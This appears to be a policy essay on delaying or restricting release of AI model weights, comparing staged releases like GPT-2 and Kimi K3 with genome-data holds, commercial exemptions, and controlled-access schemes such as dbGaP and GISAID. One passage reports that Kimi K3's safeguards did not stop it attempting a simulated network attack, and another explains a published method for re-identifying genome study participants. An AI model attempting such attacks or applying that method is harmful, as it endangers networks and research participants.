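AI developers have delayed release for quite different reasons. The best-documented early case is GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, about 1/2,000 as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and could write a coherent page on a familiar topic about half the time.

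In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 and published a much smaller one, because it worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). OpenAI admitted that some researchers could reproduce its work, but it aimed to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the implications.

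The digital-rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

OpenAI then released larger versions in steps. The February model had 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the staged release, says the intervals allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

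By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size model, and some, including Hugging Face, had chosen a similar staged approach. The delay therefore depended on the restraint of groups OpenAI didn't control. By November, however, other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI continued its staged release mainly to give the field a complete test case.

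During the nine months that OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model, researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. The result made OpenAI more cautious, but a later Cornell survey made it less so. Readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so moving from the 774-million version to the full model seemed to add little risk.

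A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, however, and released the full model.

The lack of misuse doesn't settle whether the delay was necessary. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't see every threat, and the warning may have made people more alert. OpenAI gave Cornell, Middlebury and two other universities the full model to study months before the public had it. Most of what it learned about the full model seems to have come from this private access, while the public stages mainly let it watch for misuse of weaker versions. A rule for AI models could get much of the same benefit by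 requiring developers to give testers the finished model early, without any public stages.

### From hosted access to weights

Developers who stage a release now usually offer hosted access first and publish the weights later, but keeping the weights secret in between is difficult. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with its image model Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) cites the case as a warning. It adds that stages have no standard length, though serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

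Recent intervals have been much shorter than that. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American government testing institutes published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. They tested it on a public benchmark of 41 software flaws and a simulated attack on a company network (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models, but it completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

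So 11 days were enough for a competent outsider to run a small set of tests and warn people, but not to do much about the results. Nothing in the assessment suggests that Moonshot's release date depended on the results. For the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the interval was again less than two weeks. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that nobody outside the company could check its published scores until the weights appeared.

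### What three months or twelve would buy

The benefit of a longer delay depends on what other developers are doing. If one of them is about to release an open-weight model with the same abilities, the delay achieves very little.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how many months open-weight models lag in hacking ability behind "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private. The best open-weight model the institute had tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

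Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. AISI calls this period "preparation time".

Suppose a developer has a model as good as the best closed ones and wants to publish its weights. A three-month delay provides three months of preparation time, because no other open-weight model is likely to catch up sooner. A twelve-month delay provides only four to seven months, because after that another open-weight model will probably have the same abilities. For the other five to eight months, the delay would deprive honest users of the model while attackers could get the same abilities elsewhere.

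The effect is different if every open-weight developer has to wait, because each month of delay then adds a month to the whole field's existing lag.

| Who waits | Preparation time with no delay | With a three-month delay | With a twelve-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer with a frontier model | None | 3 months | 4 to 7 months |
| Every open-weight developer | 4 to 7 months | 7 to 10 months | 16 to 19 months |

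A delay by a single developer behind the frontier can gain even less time. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking in June, but Kimi K3 beat it in the joint assessment, and Kimi K3's weights were due by 27 July. If only GLM-5.2's developer had waited, the world would have gained less than two months, whether the delay was three months or twelve.

These figures assume that the gap stays the same, which it may not, and they depend on how the gap is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap in general ability since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Raschka's December ranking put the leading open-weight model 93 days behind. On all of these estimates, a frontier developer who delayed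 release by three months would gain about three months of preparation time, but one who delayed by twelve would gain less than twelve.

The gap could be longer for the models that worry people most. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Three months later, Kimi K3 still hadn't matched it. The best American models ran code of their choice on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, in an average of 20 of the benchmark's 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. But Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 had begun to solve a set of long attack scenarios that closed models had first solved only a few months earlier. A drafter should probably expect the gap to vary by ability and avoid writing a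 single number into law.

How much preparation time helps also depends on what defenders do with it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received the update. Finding a flaw and even writing a fix during the delay doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed the fix, and attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw.

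### Whether the end date should be fixed

A hold on data protects the author's credit, so nobody else needs to see the file in the meantime, and the author can give up the hold at any time. A delay before publishing model weights is meant to benefit other people, who need the time to test the model, repair software or warn the public. They can't do much of that without access to the model. A rule that copied the Protein Data Bank's hold exactly, with the file sealed until a set date, would make users wait and leave defenders hardly better prepared. Some outsiders therefore need access during the delay, and the developer shouldn't be able to waive the delay.

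Fixed end dates are also harder to justify for models than for data. The reason for withholding data expires on its own, usually when the paper is published. Models are held back to allow time for preparation, which has no natural end. Defenders may be ready early or not at all, and a test in the final week could reveal something alarming.

Still, the crystallographers' objection to protecting authors indefinitely also applies to an open-ended delay. A developer that wanted to keep its weights for commercial reasons could always say the world wasn't ready. OpenAI's plan in August 2019 avoided both problems reasonably well. The company expected to release the full model within a few months, but said its partners' findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could change this. A legal rule could likewise set a date and list the findings that would postpone it.

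For a single frontier developer, three months seems a sensible starting point, with further delay only if someone can give a reason for it. The delay should end early if another developer publishes the weights of a similarly capable model, because holding a model back after its equal is public would protect very little. GenBank similarly releases a held sequence once its accession number appears in print. Ending the delay early would let the least cautious developer set the date for everyone else, which is a good reason to bind as many developers as possible.

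Someone other than the developer should decide whether a finding justifies a longer delay. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors could report unflattering results without fear of losing their access. The same board could rule on postponements, provided that it too has a deadline and the weights are released if the board misses it.

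## Exemptions for commercial developers

Some companies have asked journals for permission to publish a paper while keeping control of the data or code behind it, which goes further than a hold that only postpones release. Editors agreed in three prominent cases: the human genome in 2001, the rice genome in 2002 and the protein-prediction model AlphaFold 3 in 2024. Each time, the main argument for agreeing was roughly that the company might publish nothing if the journal insisted on its usual rule, leaving outsiders with even less.

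### Celera and the human genome

In May 1998 Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced they were forming Celera Genomics to sequence the human genome. They expected to spend $200 million to $250 million and finish four years before the public project. Venter promised to release data every three months. Robert Waterston, who had helped introduce daily release, objected that this was very different from overnight release. Venter replied that a company didn't have to release anything, and that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". The exchange appears in Jasny (2013), *Realities of data sharing using the genome wars as case study*, a history by the editor who handled Celera's paper at *Science*.

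Celera planned to sell subscriptions to its sequence, together with software for finding the genes in it. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year, and academic groups paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. If Celera had put its sequence in GenBank, a competitor could legally have downloaded it, added its own software and undercut Celera by selling the result. The US Supreme Court had ruled in 1991, in a case about telephone directories, that copyright doesn't protect facts, however much work went into collecting them. Another company, Incyte, was already selling public sequence with its own software in 1996.

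One idea discussed in 1999 was a protected area in GenBank where people could view Celera's data but not download them. David Lipman, the head of NCBI, said the center lacked the resources to police copying. The public project was at one point willing to give Celera a year's protection for data from a joint effort, but Celera insisted on three to five years.

The editors of *Science* were more flexible. In May 2000 they told both sides that readers must have access to the sequence, but that the journal could accept terms that stopped others from reselling it. Celera's first draft, in June, didn't satisfy them. It required companies to pay to see any data and allowed everyone else only to browse and search on Celera's own site. It also left out an escrow copy, a complete set of the data for the journal to keep, which the editors considered vital. The editors and Celera bargained for about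 six months.

Under the terms announced that December, academics could download up to one megabase, or a million bases, without signing a contract, according to Smaglik (2000). That is about one three-thousandth of the genome. To get more, they and their institution had to promise in writing not to redistribute the data. Academics could patent and sell whatever they discovered. Scientists at companies could use the sequence only for basic research and to check the paper's conclusions, and had to sign a contract that ruled out commercial use. In practice, companies had to pay. Jasny concedes that even looking at the data under this contract could be "toxic" for a company, because it might later struggle to prove that a product was not based on the data.

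Some scientists told the editors that any discrimination between readers was unethical. Computational biologists raised a more practical objection. In *An open letter to bioinformatics researchers*, Birney and Sean Eddy (2000) argued that the editors were thinking of biologists who study one gene at a time. Computational biologists pool sequences from many sources and often publish databases of their own, which Celera's contract would probably have treated as redistribution. If other companies got similar deals, researchers would have to search separate databases under separate contracts, and would miss resemblances between genes that nobody had thought to compare.

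Birney and Eddy said they would defend Celera's right to keep its data secret, and even to use the public project's data, but they objected to the company getting credit for a scientific paper without meeting the usual obligations. Harold Varmus, a former NIH director who had advised *Science* on the terms, asked Smaglik what would happen when an academic also wanted to publish a result and withhold some of the data.

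The public project's scientists moved their own paper from *Science* to *Nature*, and both papers appeared in February 2001. Venter had said that Celera's data would go into GenBank in three years, but it took about four. Agres reported in *Dueling Databases* that the company closed its subscription service in 2005 and gave GenBank 30 billion bases of human, rat and mouse sequence. By then it had earned hundreds of millions of dollars from selling access. Because biologists who disliked Celera's terms could use the public draft for free in the meantime, the exemption probably did less harm than its critics feared and less good than the editors hoped.

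### Syngenta and the rice genome

The critics had also predicted that one exception would lead to another, and a second followed within 14 months. Donald Kennedy, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, called the Celera decision "an aberration" in an interview for Russo, *Data-Sharing Forum Attracts a Crowd*, but would not rule out repeating it. On 5 April 2002, *Science* published a draft of the rice genome by Syngenta, a Swiss agricultural company that had spent about $30 million on the sequencing, according to The Independent.

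Syngenta kept the data on its own website. Academics could also get the whole genome on a CD if they signed a letter saying they wanted it for non-profit research and their institution consented. They could publish and patent what they found. Companies could check the paper's conclusions but needed a licence to commercialise anything.

It wasn't clear where non-profit research ended. Kennedy said academics could commercialise their patents, but Syngenta's spokesman thought the lawyers would have to look at that. Genome Biology's *Publication with a pinch of privatization* (2002) reports that neither the journal nor the company had a system for checking whether people kept to the terms.

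Kennedy thought exceptions should be rare and allowed only when the public benefit of getting valuable data out of trade secrecy clearly outweighed the harm of setting a precedent, according to a quotation in GRAIN's *Geneticists steamed over access to the rice genome*. Rice seemed to meet this test because so many people depend on it for food. Ron Cantrell, director of the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, welcomed the deal because it would bring information to some of the world's poorest people.

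Twenty scientists had already written to the journal's advisers to protest after hearing rumours of the paper. They included Waterston, John Sulston and Maynard Olson, who had boycotted the first Bermuda meeting. Another, Michael Ashburner of Cambridge University, told Genome Biology that companies were welcome to protect their data, but shouldn't then expect to publish what looked like a regular scientific paper. The same issue of *Science* made the double standard rather obvious, because it also carried a draft genome of another rice subspecies by a Chinese-led team, and that sequence went into GenBank.

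Syngenta began to loosen its restrictions on 23 May 2002, seven weeks after the paper, when it agreed to give the public rice project its assembled sequence and the files behind it. The project's members would use the data in confidence at first, then release them once the data met the project's quality standard. By the time of the agreement, more than 700 researchers had obtained the draft from Syngenta, according to the International Rice Genome Sequencing Project (2002). It's hard to say how much the protests influenced the agreement, because Syngenta had offered the project its sequence a week before the paper came out and had earlier paid for some of the project's groundwork in the United States (Syngenta, 2002).

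For *The Genomes of Oryza sativa* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2005), a team based mainly in Beijing took Syngenta's raw sequence from a public archive, reassembled it with their own software and combined it with the Chinese draft. The continuous stretches in both genomes became almost 1,000 times longer than in the 2002 drafts, mostly because the team combined the two. This was the kind of pooling that Birney and Eddy had worried about, and it would have been impossible with a browse-only website because it required the full data.

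### The 2003 report: the same rule for everyone

The Celera dispute also led the US National Academies to set up a committee in October 2001, with members from universities and companies. Thomas Cech, president of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biology, chaired it. The National Research Council published the committee's report, *Sharing Publication-Related Data and Materials*, in 2003.

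The committee based its rules on what it called UPSIDE, the uniform principle for sharing integral data and materials expeditiously. This principle treats publication as an exchange in which authors disclose their findings and receive credit. They have to provide enough for others to check the work and build on it, in a form that people can analyse and combine with other data. If the field has a public database, they should deposit the data there by the time of publication. Companies have the same duties as universities because they get the same credit, which can also help them attract investors, partners and staff.

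Under this requirement, an author who drew on a large private database had to release only the part that supported the paper's conclusions. A company could also sell an improved version of its published data, with better annotation or more frequent updates, as long as the original stayed free.

The committee accepted that some companies might respond by publishing less. But it thought exceptions would leave data scattered across collections that researchers couldn't search or combine. It also doubted that exceptions would lead companies to release much more, since they would still hide whatever was most valuable. It preferred consortia, in which companies and public funders produce data for general use. A company that only wanted to announce a result could issue a press release or buy an advertisement.

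The National Research Council admitted that it was hard to prove whether the long-term damage from exceptions outweighed the short-term gain, but still recommended that everyone follow the principle "without exception". The editors of *Science* later changed their instructions to authors, which came to require that any reader be able to get all the data needed to understand, assess and extend a paper's conclusions (Jasny).

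### AlphaFold 3

The question came up again in May 2024, when *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3 by Google DeepMind and its sister company, Isomorphic Labs. The AI model predicts the shape of a protein together with the molecules it binds, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. DeepMind had published the code and weights of the previous version, AlphaFold 2, and other researchers had adapted them for uses such as designing new proteins.

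This time it offered only a website. Users could make ten predictions a day for non-commercial purposes, with a limited choice of molecules. The paper came with pseudocode, an outline of the algorithms that a programmer would have to turn into working software.

The limited choice of molecules was probably a bigger problem than the daily quota. One of the paper's main claims was that the model could predict how proteins bind small molecules such as drugs, but users couldn't enter new small molecules to test this. Even the journal's referees were in a poor position to judge. Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, who reviewed the paper, asked repeatedly for the code and didn't get it.

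In an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues), Dunbrack and nine other scientists accepted that companies may profit from their inventions. But they complained that DeepMind had disclosed about as much as one would expect in an announcement on a company website, and that *Nature* had failed to enforce its own policy on code. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by 28 May, according to *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (Johnson, 2024).

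*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*. She said that the journal accepts that authors sometimes can't make their code public, and that in such cases its editors look for alternatives such as pseudocode. She also said that editors consider many factors, including biosecurity. A *Nature* editorial on 22 May added that publishing private companies' research helps others learn about and verify it, and that the journal's policy lets editors decide whether authors must release all their code.

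Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, explained the limits on access by saying that the company had to avoid compromising Isomorphic's ability to discover drugs commercially. Johnson, a doctoral student who had signed the letter, could find no statement from DeepMind that it had limited access because of biosecurity. Anyone who grants an exemption should insist on knowing which reason applies, because a biological hazard may last longer than a commercial advantage, which usually fades within a few years.

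After more than 500 people signed the letter, the companies promised on social media to release the model for academic use within six months. They did so in November 2024. Anyone could download the code, but academics had to ask Google for the weights, as VentureBeat reported, and commercial users couldn't get them.

Other groups built their own versions of AlphaFold 3. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August 2024, less than four months after the *Nature* paper describing AlphaFold 3. An American start-up, Chai Discovery, followed in September with Chai-1, which matched AlphaFold 3 on a standard test of how well a model places small molecules in proteins. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 in November, a few days after DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code, and allowed commercial use.

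These groups could move quickly because they trained on the same archive that AlphaFold 3 had mainly learned from, the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind had no secret collection of structures. The groups still needed skilled engineers and a lot of computing power, and they relied heavily on the method described in the paper. But decades of compulsory deposition had given them structures that no start-up could have produced for itself. The old rules on depositing structures probably did more to open up AlphaFold 3 than *Nature*'s policy on code.

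They had also helped DeepMind build it. Similarly, Celera used the Human Genome Project's public data to assemble its own sequence, which Francis Collins called a breach of scientific ethics. Lipman disagreed, because the scientists who deposited the data had known that anyone could use them. If public data carry no conditions on use, companies can use them without giving anything back.

### Would they have published nothing?

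The case for exemptions is stronger than it appears from the protest letters. A company that spends a fortune on a database or a model, and cannot legally stop others from copying it, has a good reason to keep it secret. Wankowicz and colleagues themselves worried that universities can no longer afford to train such models, which leaves much of the work to companies. A journal that enforces its rule by refusing every paper with access restrictions may miss some of the most important research. An editor who negotiates can at least get some access. *Science* got Celera to replace a browse-only website with downloads, and hundreds of researchers had Syngenta's rice sequence within weeks.

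The AlphaFold 3 paper may be the best example. If *Nature* had rejected it and DeepMind had kept the method private, Baidu and others would have had much less to work from.

None of the three cases shows what a company does when an editor refuses an exemption, because no editor did. But the companies seem to have wanted very much to publish these papers. Celera negotiated for half a year and made concessions. Within a week of publication, DeepMind promised to release its weights, even though only its reputation among scientists was still at stake. Editors could probably have asked for more before accepting the papers.

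Refusing the exemptions would also have done less harm than the editors feared, at least for the human and rice genomes. The public human sequence was in GenBank by the time Celera's paper appeared, and Syngenta itself expected a complete public rice genome within about 18 months. An exemption is much easier to justify when nobody else is close to producing the same thing.

All three companies eventually relaxed their terms, so the exemptions worked rather like holds without an agreed end date. The editors could have set a date, but they left readers to rely on Venter's promise and a social media post. DeepMind kept its promise and Celera was about a year late in keeping its own, but nobody could have done much if either had changed its mind. An exemption with a set expiry date would have protected most of what these companies were selling and been much easier to defend.

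### Developers that do not need a journal

DeepMind wants scientific credit as well as sales, and two of AlphaFold's creators won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Most frontier AI developers have less need to publish in journals and can announce models on their own websites, as OpenAI did with its video generator Sora.

The threat to publish nothing also makes little sense as an argument against a law, because a company can't escape a legal duty by not submitting a paper. A legislature should worry that developers will leave its market or lose money, not that they will stop publishing papers.

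Exempting commercial developers from a release mandate would be a poor response, because companies train nearly all frontier models and the exemption would excuse almost everyone the mandate was meant to cover. A better mandate would include these developers but adjust what it requires of them.

*Science*'s demand for an escrow copy is a useful precedent for such exemptions, and a testing institute that holds a developer's weights could take the journal's role. If the developer had agreed to release the weights on a certain date, the institute could release them then without the company's help, provided that the model still seemed safe.

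The National Research Council's distinction between data that support a claim and the rest of a database also applies to AI models. Suppose a developer says that its model won't help people break into computers. Outsiders need enough access to test that claim, but they may not need the weights. AlphaFold 3's website shows how easily hosted access can fall short. A rule that accepts hosted access as a substitute for release should guarantee testers enough use of the model to get a reliable answer, and let them try the tasks the developer makes claims about.

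An exemption of more than about a year would be hard to justify on commercial grounds, because open-weight models have recently been less than a year behind the best hosted ones. The gap has been this short even though chatbot developers have no counterpart to the Protein Data Bank, a single public archive with most of the data a competitor needs for training.

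## Controlled access: releasing only to approved users

Under controlled access, outsiders can find out that a data set exists, but only approved applicants who accept conditions on its use can download it. Geneticists have worked under this arrangement for years when they study human DNA. There, its purpose is to protect the people who gave the DNA. Academics who want AlphaFold 3's weights face a similar arrangement and have to request them from Google.

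The Human Genome Project could publish everything it sequenced because it was assembling one reference genome from a few anonymous donors, with no medical records attached. Within a few years, researchers were running genome-wide association studies. These compare people who have a disease with people who don't, at hundreds of thousands of places in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. A file from such a study can link a person's DNA to their diagnoses. In its policy for these studies, NIH (2007) pointed out that the data could reveal someone's risk of disease or who their father was.

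The NIH therefore set up two tiers of access in its Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). Only approved researchers could get individual records, but anyone could download pooled results, such as the share of cases and of controls who carried each variant. Geneticists assumed that no individual could be identified from averages over many people.

### How pooled data gave people away

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that this assumption was wrong. Suppose an investigator already has someone's DNA profile and wants to know whether that person took part in a study. At each variable place in the genome, the profile has a value of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the person's two copies carry a particular letter. The investigator compares this value with the letter's frequency in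 the study's pool and in a reference population of similar ancestry:

D = |person − reference| − |person − pool|

Someone who is in the pool pulls its frequencies very slightly towards their own values, so D tends to be a little above zero. For anyone else it should average out to about zero. The investigator then combines the results from all the places, where s is their number:

T = average of D ÷ (standard deviation of D ÷ √s)

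A single place reveals almost nothing. But with 500,000 places, √s is about 700, so an average shift of only a hundredth of the standard deviation gives a T of about 7, and chance would almost never produce a score that high.

The researchers tested the method on DNA they had mixed themselves. In pools of more than 40 people, it identified every contributor they looked for and nobody else, even when one person supplied only about 0.1% of the DNA. It worked nearly as well with 50,000 places. However, it sometimes confused contributors with their close relatives.

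An investigator who identified someone among the cases would learn that the person had the disease. The NIH removed the pooled files from public view on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper came out. Journals had been requiring authors to make such data available, according to NIH (2008). The Wellcome Trust and the Broad Institute, a large American genetics centre, also withdrew their files. David Craig, one of the paper's authors, said the NIH had taken the risk very seriously "even though it really sounds kind of farfetched" (*NIH reins in genome access*, The Scientist).

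The attack needed a detailed DNA profile from another source, and few people outside research had one. NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008) called the removal preemptive because the agency expected such profiles to become more common.

The restriction lasted ten years, until the NIH reopened the pooled results of most studies in November 2018. It kept controls on studies with particular privacy risks, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatised traits. NIH's *Access to Genomic Summary Results* explains that the agency knew of no one who had used pooled results to identify a participant, except in research meant to show that it was possible. Similar results had appeared in papers and other databases throughout the decade, so the restriction may not have protected participants much.

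The NIH still had a good reason to remove the files before studying the risk, because it could put them back later. A developer that restricts a model can likewise publish it later. But ten years is a long time to leave a precaution in place, so a rule that restricts access should include a date for reviewing the decision.

### Applying for data, step by step

Under the current dbGaP agreement, which NIH updated in January 2025, an applicant must be a permanent employee at about the level of a tenure-track professor. Students and postdoctoral fellows can use the data only under an approved supervisor. The applicant names the data sets, describes the planned research in a paragraph or two, and lists the key staff, including a senior IT official. An official with authority to bind the institution must also sign. Collaborators at another university must submit their own application.

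The application then goes to a data access committee. *Navigating data sharing in research*, by Lewis, Clayton and colleagues, describes the committee's two main checks. It asks whether the project fits the participants' consent, which might allow only research on one disease or only non-profit work. It also asks whether the researcher and institution are genuine.

Committees review requests in different ways. In a global survey of committee members, *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* found that 11% of committees let a single member process a request, while 37% used the full committee. Final decisions had to be unanimous at 41% of committees and needed only a majority at another 41%. The same application could presumably pass one committee and fail another. For 71% of the members, the work wasn't explicitly part of their job description.

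Successful applicants get renewable one-year access to the data, which they may use only for the approved project. They promise to keep the files secure, not to try to identify anyone, and not to sell the data or share them outside the approved group. They report on their work every year. At the end they must destroy their copies, except for an encrypted minimum that they may need to support published results. The NIH posts each approved researcher's name and project on a public website.

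If something goes wrong, the researcher and institution have 24 hours to tell the NIH and three more working days to send a detailed report. The NIH can suspend or end their access. By July 2018, the NIH had approved 42,292 requests and recorded 38 violations, equal to about 0.1% of approved requests, according to its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*.

The penalties were mild. In NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018), a user who emailed unencrypted data to other approved users lost access for a month, and one who put participants' details on a public website lost it for three months. Another followed a journal's data-sharing rule by giving it data for peer review, which broke the NIH's rules. The NIH made several of the mistakes itself. In one case, a software bug recorded a refusal as an approval,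 and the applicant downloaded the data.

The low recorded rate of violations may understate the true rate, because the NIH mostly relied on people to report themselves. GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the NIH did not proactively check whether users followed its security rules and might be missing violations.

Committees also can't do much about a harmful project with a respectable description. Lewis and colleagues cite allegations that people with access to data from a large study of adolescents' brains misused it for research on race. Their own project, a network of ten research sites, limited what data it collected as well as who could access it. After some American states restricted abortion and gender-affirming care, the network decided not to collect certain medical codes related to either, because someone might use the records to take legal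 action against participants.

### Months of waiting

Controlled access often draws complaints from the people it is supposed to serve. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019) describes the experience of a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, that compares children's tumours with thousands of others to look for possible treatments. A straightforward application took two to three months and a complicated one up to six. One request to a Canadian partner needed approval from the country's finance ministry. After finding a data set it wanted, the team needed five to six months on average to obtain the data and prepare them for use.

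Applicants wasted some of that time because they couldn't see the data they were applying for. The team once waited a few months for permission to use a data set that an author had recommended, then found that it contained the wrong kind of data. The right set was in the same archive but mislabeled, so the team had to apply again. Over about two years, the team also spent roughly 350 hours on more than 166 samples that turned out to be too poor in quality to use.

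Other researchers have had somewhat better experiences. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* surveyed genetic epidemiologists and found that 75% of those who had received dbGaP data got them within five months, but only 32% thought it was easy to apply. Controlled access can also be quicker. Dementias Platform UK, which handles requests for dozens of medical studies, aims for a decision in 28 days. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* reports a median of 28 days and a mean of 40. If a study's committee hasn't answered after 200 days, the platform closes the request.

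### Countries of concern and AI models

In April 2025 the NIH barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access repositories. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) presents the ban as a security measure that also covers Hong Kong and Macau. The ban also ended projects already under way, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*.

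The ban wasn't a response to known misconduct by these users. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the NIH told GAO that it had confirmed 40 violations between 2018 and 2024 and that no breach was related to an adversarial country. American intelligence officials were worried about what foreign governments might do with the data, and a government that misused the data would be unlikely to report it. But the ban also removed access for researchers who had followed every rule, and a researcher in Shanghai could qualify again only by moving to a country the ban didn't cover.

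A notice from the previous week, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), is more directly relevant to AI. In it, NIH warned that a generative model trained on controlled data might disclose the data. The agency therefore treats such a model, including its parameters, as a "data derivative" covered by the same agreement as the data. Approved users may still train these models if NIH has agreed to that use, but they can share the models only with collaborators who are also approved users, and must delete them when the project closes. They can renew an expiring project to keep a model until the agency issues fuller guidance. NIH also reminds researchers not to paste controlled data into public chatbots.

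The reasoning is close to that of 2008. Model weights, like pooled statistics, summarize many records, and someone may be able to work out what those records contained. A law that required every developer to publish its weights would conflict with this agreement whenever a developer had trained a model on controlled data. The law should exempt such models, but only if the developer can show that it used the data. Otherwise, some companies might add a few restricted records to their training data to escape the law.

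### GISAID: quick access on the database's terms

Controlled access normally means that someone reviews each request. In a draft policy, NIH (2025) proposed that a repository shouldn't count as controlled-access if it only requires users to register. GISAID, the Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data, falls between simple registration and case-by-case review. Users register with an institutional email address and accept binding terms, but they don't need approval for a research project before seeing the data.

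The GISAID database opened in 2008, after a dispute over bird flu. Indonesia had stopped sending virus samples abroad, complaining that companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Many laboratories also feared that better-equipped groups would download their sequences and publish first. To reassure them, GISAID requires users to credit the laboratories that supplied the data and make an effort to collaborate with them, and forbids users to pass the data on to people who haven't registered.

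GISAID worked very well for getting sequences quickly. Chinese scientists shared early coronavirus genomes through it in January 2020, and by 2023 it held more than 15 million. GISAID let other scientists use the data at once and relied on its terms to protect the submitter, rather than hiding the data for a while as a hold does.

GISAID's ban on redistributing data, like Celera's contract, hindered people who wanted to combine sequences and republish the results. In early 2021 hundreds of scientists signed an open letter asking laboratories to put coronavirus genomes in the fully open databases as well. GISAID's supporters, including scientists in poorer countries, replied that many laboratories shared data only because of the restrictions. The large number of laboratories that had chosen GISAID was some evidence for this.

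A more serious dispute began in March 2023, when an international group of scientists downloaded sequences that Chinese researchers had uploaded to GISAID. The sequences came from the Huanan market in Wuhan, where many of the first known COVID-19 patients had worked or shopped. The group posted an analysis that bore on how the pandemic started. GISAID suspended the scientists' access and accused them of breaking its terms by publishing ahead of the researchers who had supplied the data. The scientists denied this and said they had tried to collaborate, and GISAID later restored their access. In April 2023, an investigation by *Science* raised questions about who oversaw the database and how it decided to suspend users.

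The process was poor whether or not the scientists broke the terms. A promise to make an effort to collaborate is vague enough that honest people can disagree about what it requires. GISAID also wrote the terms, judged the case and controlled the data, and a scientist who thought its decision unfair had no independent body to turn to.

### Approved users of AI models

Anthropic announced its own two-tier scheme on 9 November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Both products are the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

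Such a split makes sense because a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. A company testing its own network and a criminal planning to break into it may ask for the same thing. A safeguard strict enough to stop the criminal will probably block the company too, unless the developer knows who is asking.

Anthropic doesn't give customers the weights for Mythos, so it can end their access immediately. A dbGaP user downloads a copy of the data, and the NIH has to take the user's word that they destroyed it.

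The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a more general scheme in January 2026. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, sort tools into four risk levels and set looser conditions for hosted access than for the full model:

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through hosted access |
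|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

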